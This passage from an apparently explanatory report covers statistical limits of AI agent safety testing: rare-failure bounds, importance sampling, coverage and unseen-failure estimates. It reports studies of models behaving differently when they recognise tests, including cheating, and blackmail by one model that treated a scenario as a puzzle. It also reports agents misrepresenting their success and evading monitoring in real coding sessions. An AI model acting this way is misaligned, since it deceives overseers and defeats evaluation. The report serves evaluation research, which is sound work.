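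Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists more specific limits, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The agent tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which covered coding and computer use, are limited in another way. The company ran them without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results apply to the model and not to the whole system that customers use.

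### Faulty simulators and near-copies

A simulated tool can behave in ways that a real one never would. When a language model simulates a file server, it may list a folder in both its old and new locations after the agent has moved it. An agent that deletes the apparent duplicate would destroy the only copy, but the simulator would be at fault. The error could also hide a real weakness if the strange listing prompts the agent to stop and ask.

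Jia and colleagues reduced this risk with software that tracks the state of each simulated tool. Two students also reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios for realism, tool design and correct labels, and 95.9% of their judgments were favourable. But the researchers acknowledge that their simulator can't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real use. Unreliable instruments are among the first things an ATHEANA analyst would look for, so a suite that mostly leaves them out could miss important contexts.

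Generated scenarios can also be near-copies of one another. Bloom has a diversity setting that controls this. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variants of each. When Gupta and colleagues varied the details of their scenarios, some still almost always brought out the behaviour and others almost never did, so further variants of those scenarios add little information.

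Statisticians use a standard formula to estimate how many independent tests a set of similar ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, $m$ is the number in each group of variants, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With 50 tests in groups of five and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the suite provides about as much information as 15 independent tests. The 67 scenarios in each ForesightSafety-SAGE subcategory share seven seeds and one specification, so they probably also provide less information than 67 independent tests would. Shang and colleagues accounted for this correlation by treating all variants of one original record as a group when they calculated the uncertainty of their results.

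### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more serious problem because it can change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the latest figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

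These figures do not show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, which is cheema's main objection. The audit will make a model look too safe if it is more careful when it suspects a test, and may make it look too dangerous if it treats the test as a game.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested is a less reliable measure. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

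Experiments have found effects in both directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. It is still relevant to the audit figures because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

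Google DeepMind researchers found the opposite effect in Gemini, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. When the model treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a test of its abilities, it took more unethical actions. In one run, it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, helps to reconcile these results. It examined long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models studied made the right choice less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in production. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but giving it an objective for the test shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

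The line in peralice's experiment also revealed the purpose of the test by mentioning agent behaviour, which could be why it had such a large effect. Similarly, a disk-space agent that thinks it is in a speed test may delete files that it would keep if it thought the test was about data loss.

### Making tests more realistic

Anthropic's researchers tried to make Petri's scenarios harder to recognise as tests. They identified two kinds of clue: those in the task itself, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, and those in the surroundings, such as inconsistent tool replies or an obviously planted temptation. Removing clues from the task would often change what the test measures, so they concentrated on the surroundings. They rewrote the seed instructions by hand and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a new version of any that looks implausible.

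| Change | Median drop in evaluation awareness, Claude models |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seed instructions | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These figures are relative to the original rate and count only cases in which the model mentioned the test in its reasoning. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer unrequested actions, but Anthropic thinks this was often because they overlooked temptations that were now better hidden. So a lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test doesn't always mean the model is safer.

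Another approach is to use real materials. Anthropic has given Petri's auditor a library of system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that goes further by running the target inside the software that customers use, with its real instructions and tools. This leaves the auditor less to invent, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake that the target could detect, but it also has less control over the scenario. Meridian Labs recommends Dish for realistic tests of deployed coding agents, and ordinary Petri for testing a specific hypothesis.

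Testers can also start from records of real work. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test that resamples Claude sessions to check for destructive actions. The tester takes a recorded session up to a chosen point and has a model continue from there, so the context before that point is real. If the test runs for more than a step or two, the tester still has to simulate the tools' replies.

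Researchers can also use real records to study what agents do when nobody has designed a test for them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 47.1% in ForesightSafety-SAGE because the behaviours are too different, but unlike that figure, they come from situations that users created.

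Recorded sessions contain only what has already happened, so a rare combination may not appear in them. A tester could add one by editing a record, as Shang and colleagues did, but this would put some invented material back in. Hsu and Arnesen are starting to track the gap between tests and production directly, which would show whether changes like these make an agent's choices in tests more like its choices in production.

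## What does a set of tests without a failure show?

A set of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on how often an agent fails. The limit depends on the number of independent tests, and it is never zero. It applies only to the mix of situations in the tests, so the agent's owner needs a separate reason to expect the same result in use.

Developers often report zero failures without giving an upper limit on the failure rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write that "zero is not a rate". They mention a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs, and they cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review.

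### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. A clean result becomes less likely as the failure rate rises, so a tester can work out the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

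The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result is called the rule of three. If $n$ independent runs produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The bound is about 1% for 300 runs and about 0.11% for the 2,800 runs of o4-mini.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would complete the whole set of tests without a failure less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

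*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact version of the formula, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, to published test suites for language models. If none of the 520 prompts in one of these suites, AdvBench, leads to a harmful response, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would complete such a test without a failure.

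| True failure rate | Passes 520 tests | Passes 2,100 tests | Passes 10,000 tests | Tests needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A suite of this size is large enough to detect common failures, but a model that fails on one item in 10,000 will usually pass every item.

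How much a tester should learn from a clean result, one with no failures, depends on which failure rates the tester is comparing. Kaur compares each rate with half that rate. In 520 tests, a clean result is almost 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000. Even a single failure can be evidence of safety. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 tests, so one failure fits a rate of 0.5% better.

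The strength of evidence a regulator needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a model's failure rate is either an unsafe rate or a safe rate half as high, and the regulator initially thinks both equally likely. If the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, tests without a failure must shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes 915 tests if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

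### What counts as one test

All these figures assume independent tests. In practice, many prompts are variants of a few templates, and generated scenarios often are too. In Kaur's example, prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so the effective number of tests is only 29% of the nominal number. A suite of 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 2%.

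Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modelling the correlation directly. The beta-binomial, a standard model for this, gives a bound of about 1.2% here, which is still twice the original.

What counts as a test also depends on what the testers want to measure. If they run the disk-space agent 300 times with the same stale backup report, they have 300 tests of what it does with that report. But those runs count as little more than one test of the agent's overall failure rate, because they cover only one of the many situations it will encounter.

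Kaur found a similar difficulty in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which gives a count of four harmful results on 328 prompts, though the testers drew five responses to each prompt. A reader can therefore estimate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts lead to harmful results, but can't estimate the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

Results for one wording may not hold even for a close paraphrase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst of 25 rewordings raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

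The number of times each request is tested also matters. When the same model answered each of 313 harmful requests once, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer, but with 10,000 answers per request, 74% drew at least one.

Kaur treats an adaptive attack as a single trial, however many attempts it includes, because the attempts are not independent and their chances of success differ. Suppose a red-teamer spends a day on the disk-space agent and tries 100 situations, choosing each one based on how the last one went. Putting $n=100$ into the rule of three would give a bound of 3%, which this single trial does not support. For a second trial, the team has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

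### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

A single campaign can still be worth more than thousands of fixed prompts. Its value depends on how often it succeeds against an unsafe model, $q_1$, and how often it succeeds against a safe one, $q_0$. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

The table applies this to some of Kaur's illustrative rates.

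| Success against unsafe model | Success against safe model | Failed campaigns | Odds of safety rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 (no change) |

A campaign of the kind in the top row that finds no failure gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the tester wants to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The same result from a campaign of the kind in the bottom row gives no evidence of safety, although that campaign has the same 90% success rate against unsafe models. An attack that controls everything around the agent could easily be of this second kind, because it makes almost any agent fail.

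To measure $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe. For the disk-space agent, they could instruct a copy to treat every backup report as current, then count how many independent campaigns detect it deleting the wrong files. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

Measuring $q_0$ is harder, because the testers would need an agent they already know is acceptable, but an upper limit on $q_0$ is enough for a cautious estimate. The positive control can also mislead them if the real agent recognises the test and hides a weakness that the control shows.

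Kaur also assumes the failure rates for the eight suites, and the tests count only failures that the judge flags. If the judge misses one failure in five, the bound from 520 clean tests rises from 0.57% to 0.72%. Kaur argues that for sufficiently rare failures, no feasible number of clean tests could provide the required evidence. That conclusion assumes independent tests with a fixed failure rate, and it would change if an adaptive method could find rare failures in far fewer attempts. Kaur regards whether such a method exists as an open question.

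### Random and directed tests of the disk-space agent

The disk-space example specifies the agent's true failure rates, so we can calculate how often different tests would miss the problem. Overall, the agent deletes the only good copy of data in 0.35% of runs. In the worst context, which combines a stale report, a failing disk and a tight deadline, it does so in 30%.

| Test | Chance of seeing no failure |
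|---|---|
| 300 runs drawn at random from actual use | 35% |
| 300 runs in the nominal context | 97% |
| 10 runs with only a stale report | 90% |
| 10 runs in the worst context | 3% |

The 300 random runs have about a 95% chance of including the worst context at least once. But they include it only about three times on average, and the agent behaves safely in 70% of the runs with that context. A tester would need about 856 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

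After 300 random runs without a failure, the tester could properly report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The bound would be correct, since the true rate is lower, but the company would still lose data about once in 286 runs.

Ten runs in the worst context are much more likely to expose the fault, provided somebody has thought of that context. But they don't measure the overall failure rate, which also depends on how often the context arises.

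Directed tests are also weak evidence that the overall failure rate is low. Suppose the company repairs the agent, and 300 new runs in the worst context produce no failure. The upper bound on the failure rate in that context is then 1%. If the context makes up 1% of actual use, it contributes at most about 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate.

These runs leave the other 99% of use untested. To show that the nominal context contributes at most 1 failure per 1,000 runs, the tester would need about 2,850 runs there without a failure. A structured search like ATHEANA's can therefore save many runs in finding a fault and checking its repair, but it saves far fewer in showing that ordinary runs are safe.

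### Turning directed tests into a rate

A tester who knows how common each context is can run the dangerous ones more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $P(c)$ be the share of context $c$ in actual use, $Q(c)$ its share of the tests, and $r(c)$ the failure rate in it. Then

$$\sum_c P(c)\,r(c) = \sum_c Q(c)\,\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}\,r(c)$$

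The left side is ATHEANA's sum. The right side is an average over the tests, with each failure weighted by $P(c)/Q(c)$. A failure in a context ten times as common in the tests as in use therefore counts as a tenth of a failure.

Suppose the tester runs the disk-space agent 100 times in each of its three contexts and gets a typical result.

| Context | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
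|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95% | 33.3% | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Stale report only | 4% | 33.3% | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Stale report, failing disk and tight deadline | 1% | 33.3% | 0.03 | 30 | 0.90 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 31 | 1.02 |

The agent failed in about 10% of the tests, but the weighted total of 1.02 failures over 300 runs gives an estimated failure rate in use of 0.34%, close to the true 0.35%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 2,700 random runs.

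*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes an early use of this method on an agent's starting conditions. The method draws conditions from their ordinary distribution, is more likely to keep those that look more dangerous, and then weights the results to correct for this selection.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. Failures clustered heavily around particular values. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A search learned which values caused failures and concentrated the tests on them.

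In the best case, this method gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer runs. The model in that case took the majority answer from 16 attempts, which filtered out its random mistakes and left the systematic ones. With only four attempts, the method saved almost no runs on the same problem. The method helps little when failures are spread thinly over many contexts.

### When reweighting breaks down

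Reweighting cannot correct for a context that the tests leave out. If nobody thought to test a stale report together with a failing disk, the estimate for the disk-space agent would centre on about 0.05%, a seventh of the true rate, and nobody could tell from the results that it was too low.

Large weights can also make the estimate jump. In about one in a hundred series of tests, the agent would fail once in the nominal context. That failure has a weight of 2.85, so it would raise the estimate from 0.34% to about 1.3%. Testers can limit such jumps by mixing ordinary runs in with the directed ones, as Kim and colleagues did. If a tenth of the tests come from the ordinary mix, no failure can have a weight above ten.

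The weights also depend on $P(c)$, which Kim and colleagues knew exactly because they defined the mix of problems themselves. Someone testing an agent usually has to estimate $P(c)$, and any error in that estimate carries over to the final rate.

### Reweighting the agent's own choices

Even in a known context, an agent may fail too rarely for a tester to see a failure. Several groups have therefore applied the same correction to the model's responses in a fixed context. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled responses from it, and weighted each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful response 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary repeated sampling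 with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

This gets harder with longer tasks, because a run's weight is the product of the weights for every word or action in it. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 steps, always in the same direction, the final weight is about 17,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a few enormous weights can then dominate the estimate or make it collapse. An altered model may also fail often in one way but rarely in the ways that matter most in the original.

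Yang and colleagues deal with this by training the altered model to fail more often while keeping the weights stable. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but they used only two models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, and events whose true probability they could check.

Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse the effect of a model's safety training until failures become common, measure how fast the failure rate is changing at that point, and extrapolate back to the original model. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. On longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms, extrapolation avoided large errors that occurred with reweighting.

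All these methods need access to the model's weights or its word-by-word probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. They also don't show how often the context occurs.

### From the tests to actual use

The bounds above apply to an agent in use only if the tester can link the mix of contexts in the tests to the mix in actual use. Kaur gives an extreme example in which all the failures happen in one group of contexts that almost never appears in the tests but makes up nearly all of actual use. The agent can then pass every test and fail nearly every time in use, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

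To rule this out, the tester has to assume something about how far the two mixes differ. One sufficient assumption is that no context is more than $M$ times as common in use as in the tests. No failure then has a weight above $M$, so $n$ independent clean tests give

$$p_{\text{use}} \;\le\; M\,p_{\text{test}} \;\lesssim\; \frac{3M}{n}$$

If the disk-space agent passed 300 tests drawn evenly from its three contexts, $M$ would be 2.85, because the nominal context makes up 95% of use but only a third of the tests. The bound on the failure rate in use would be 2.85%, compared with 1% for 300 random runs. If the tests omitted a context, no finite $M$ would exist.

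The prompts in standard test suites differ a lot from ordinary user queries. Kaur compared two suites with 9,089 real queries and found that, by a standard measure, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The suites may still be useful for judging deliberate attacks, since real attacks could resemble the test prompts much more closely than ordinary queries do.

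A failure rate measured precisely on test prompts can still differ from the rate in actual use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive responses. Its search moves towards worse responses in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so three stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a thousand. An ordinary red-teaming search doesn't keep track of these probabilities. But the prompts come from random points in another model's vocabulary, and changing that model changes the results. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

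Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to link test results directly to behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replacements with the rates after release.

Their data show that a test without failures can miss a real change. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts drew no unsafe responses about extremism from GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. In actual use, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. The simulation correctly predicted an increase but underestimated the new rate at 1.3.

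OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5 times, and most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system rather than to changes in what users asked. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they did better where the rate had changed substantially.

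Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a collection of earlier tool replies. When another model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

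This method still can't measure rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million would contain no examples of it about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards dangerous conversations and correcting for the skew afterwards, which is another use of importance sampling.

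Past records are also a poor guide when people start to use an agent differently. The disk-space agent's logs might show that stale reports and failing disks coincide in 1% of runs, but a company that moves to new servers would have to estimate the figure again. Attackers can also make a rare context common.

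## Can the share of contexts covered be measured?

A tester can measure coverage exactly against a list, and can sometimes estimate how much remains to be found in a fixed source of test situations. Nobody can measure the share of all possible contexts that have been tested, because nobody has a complete list of them or an agreed way to count them. Anyone making a coverage claim, which is a statement about untested contexts based on tested ones, therefore has to specify what they are counting.

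The choice matters a great deal for the disk-space agent. Suppose a tester has tried the nominal context and the one with the stale report, but has never thought of the one that adds a failing disk and a tight deadline.

| What is counted | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Contexts | 67% |
| Runs in actual use | 99% |
| Deletions of the only good copy | 14% |

All three figures are correct, but the tester would report 100% coverage instead, because the tester's list leaves out the third context and the tests cover the other two.

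### Working through a list

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives a typical list of the risks of adding a language model to software such as a clinical research platform. The list has six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and deliberate misuse. Each category has its own tests, such as questions with known answers for factual errors. A team that has run all the tests can truthfully claim full coverage of the list.

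That claim is useful because it shows that nobody forgot about bias or privacy. But it shows little about how thoroughly the team tested each category, since one test in each would also give 100%. It also shows nothing about risks that are not on the list. Zhou wrote the list for an assistant that answers questions, so it has no entry for a group of agents that each leave a problem for the others to handle.

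A grid of guide words has the same limits. Ten groups of guide words and four unsafe actions make 40 cells, and a tester could write a scenario for every cell without thinking to rename a tool. The list of 16 subcategories in ForesightSafety-SAGE is limited in the same way.

*Who Tests the Testers?* tries to measure what an existing agent benchmark leaves out. It derives safety rules from the benchmark, generates new unsafe cases, and counts how many the rules fail to catch. In an email environment with GPT-4o-mini, the rules missed 31.8% of the cases from simply prompting a model, 40.0% of those from SIRAJ, and 56.4% of those from systematically enumerating tool calls.

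The benchmark was the same each time, so the size of the gap depends on how good the search is. A better generator might find a larger gap. The paper describes complete coverage as unattainable in practice.

### Covering combinations

Software testers have a more demanding standard, which counts combinations of conditions. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations. A tester might be able to run them all, but thirty conditions would make more than a billion.

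A common compromise is to cover every *pair*. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings: both present, both absent, or only one of the two present. That makes 180 pairs of values, and six tests are enough to include them all. Here is one way to do it for the disk-space agent:

| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale backup report | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
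| Failing disk | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Tight deadline | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Engineer does not reply | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Folder named "temp" | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Backup rule only in a document | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Too few files safe to delete | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Instruction to persist | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Very long log to read | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Delete tool asks for confirmation | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |

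Each condition is present in three of the last five tests, and no two conditions have the same three tests. Two different sets of three out of five always overlap, so any two conditions occur together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition also occurs at least once without the other, and test 1 has neither.

If a pair of conditions always makes the agent fail, at least one of these six tests will reveal it. But 30 of the 120 possible sets of three conditions never occur in the same test. One of these sets is the stale report, the failing disk and the tight deadline, although any two of them do occur together. A tester could therefore report that the suite covers every pair and still miss the worst context in the example.

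How much this matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected evidence from medical devices, a browser, a server and a NASA database. In the NASA system, 67% of the failures needed only one specific value. Tests of all pairs would have caught 93%, and tests of all triples 98%. No failure in the four kinds of software needed more than six values, but Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

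Covering triples is not much harder. Thirteen tests can include every setting of every three conditions out of ten, and going from ten conditions to a hundred only roughly doubles that number. The number grows much faster with the number of values per condition. If each of the ten conditions had four possible values, covering all triples would take 151 tests. Choosing tests at random would take more than 900.

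The guarantee is weaker for an AI agent because the agent behaves partly at random. An ordinary program that fails under certain conditions usually fails every time, so one run of each test is enough. The disk-space agent fails in 30% of runs in its worst context, so a single run there would miss the problem 70% of the time. A tester who doesn't know which of the 13 tests is the dangerous one would have to run each nine times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. That makes 117 runs, still far fewer than the 856 needed when drawing at random from actual use. But if the failure rate in that context were 1%, the tester would need 299 runs of each test, or 3,887 in total.

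Other conditions in the same test can also hide a failure. For example, if the delete tool requires confirmation in the only test that combines the three dangerous conditions, the agent might stop and check.

It is also unclear whether agents follow the pattern Kuhn and colleagues found. In ordinary code, a bug often depends on a few "if" statements, so a few values are enough to trigger it, but an agent's choice could depend a little on everything it has read. The experiments on threats, persistence and oversight are encouraging because changing one or two features had large effects, though the researchers had picked features they expected to matter.

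### Estimating what is still unseen

Another approach is to estimate from the tests already run how much they have missed. The best-known method comes from wartime code-breaking. The statistician I. J. Good worked on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and published it in 1953, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts.

Suppose a tester runs an agent 200 times in situations drawn independently from a fixed mix, and 12 types of failure appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new type is

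$$\frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

The reasoning is simple if each run shows at most one type of failure. Imagine shuffling the 200 runs. The last run in the new order shows something new only if its type appears nowhere else, and 12 of the 200 runs meet that condition. In symbols, if $f_1$ is the number of types seen once in $n$ runs and $p_i$ is the chance that a run shows type $i$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

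The right side is the chance that a run shows a type not seen in the previous $n-1$ runs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the method to language models and calls the total probability of everything unseen the "missing mass".

The estimate gives the combined probability of the missing types, not how many there are or how bad they are. One type that occurred in 6% of runs would almost certainly have appeared already, so the missing 6% is probably spread over many rarer types, perhaps dozens that each occur once in a thousand runs. The estimate is also rough, because the 12 types could easily have been 8 or 16, which would give 4% or 8%.

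The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a "type". It will be high if every deleted folder is a separate type, because many types will then appear only once, but it may fall to zero if "deletes the wrong files" is a single type.

### What software testers learned

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It compares a fuzzer to an ecologist in a rainforest who catches some insects, counts the species, and uses the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many remain undiscovered. For a fuzzer, a "species" might be a path through the program's code.

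If 200 runs show no failures, no type of failure has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That is plainly too optimistic, because the upper bound on the failure rate is still above zero. Böhme therefore counts every new behaviour of the program. A new bug is itself a new behaviour, so new bugs should be at least as rare as new behaviours.

A tester could count an agent's new sequences of tool calls in the same way, but this could miss the disk-space agent's most serious failure, which is deleting data that has no good copy. The agent uses the same delete command whether or not a good copy exists, so this failure might not produce a new sequence.

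Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate. This was somewhat surprising because Good–Turing assumes that the chance of finding a given bug stays fixed during the search. With this fuzzer the chance changes, because it keeps inputs that reached new code and makes variations on them.

A later paper, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, reports that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the residual risk for fuzzers that learn. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might need to search orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level of risk. The same problem would affect adaptive methods, such as CART, that search for agent failures.

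The estimate is also too high when a single run reaches many new code elements at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a part of the code that no earlier run had reached, raising the number of elements seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain an element seen only once. There are three such runs, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

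The correction is easy to apply to agents, which can fail in several ways during one long task. If 5 of the 12 rare failures in the earlier example had occurred in the same run, only 8 runs would contain a rare failure, and the estimate would fall from 6% to 4%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It gives an upper bound on the chance of an unseen type of failure, and the bound remains valid no matter when the tester stops. Testers naturally want to stop when the numbers look good, and doing so would invalidate an ordinary bound.

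The method also worked when one session contained several types of failure, and with different definitions of a new type. In one version, GPT-5.6 Sol grouped failures by how developers would mitigate them, which is a sensible definition for developers who have to fix the failures.

### Comparing two teams

Ecologists also estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Testers can do something similar with two independent teams. Suppose one team finds 20 dangerous contexts and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's contexts. If it finds about half of all contexts, its 15 imply a total of 30:

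$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The teams have found 25 different contexts between them, so about five would remain.

The calculation assumes that one team's finding a context doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. It also assumes that the contexts are about equally easy to find, that the agent doesn't change in the meantime, and that the teams can tell when they have found the same context.

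Teams of experts are likely to break the first two assumptions. Suppose there are another 70 contexts so subtle that neither team would think of them. The two lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30 when the true number was 100. Contexts like these worried the nuclear reviewer, who thought that some of the most important combinations would be very hard to postulate.

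Agreement between similar searchers, such as the users of ATHEANA and CESA, is therefore weak evidence that few contexts remain to be found. Two language models trained on much the same text could also find the same contexts for reasons unrelated to how many exist. If one team starts from the other's results, the calculation fails completely. If the teams divide the work, the overlap will be too small and the estimate of the total number of contexts too high.

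A better design would use searchers that differ as much as possible, perhaps analysts using methods from the nuclear industry and an automated search. The estimate could still be too low, but a large overlap between their findings would be stronger evidence of good coverage.

### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

An agent in wide use will meet far more situations than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast how bad the worst of these will be. The method measures how close the model comes to failing on each test input, even if it never fails.

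For each input, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

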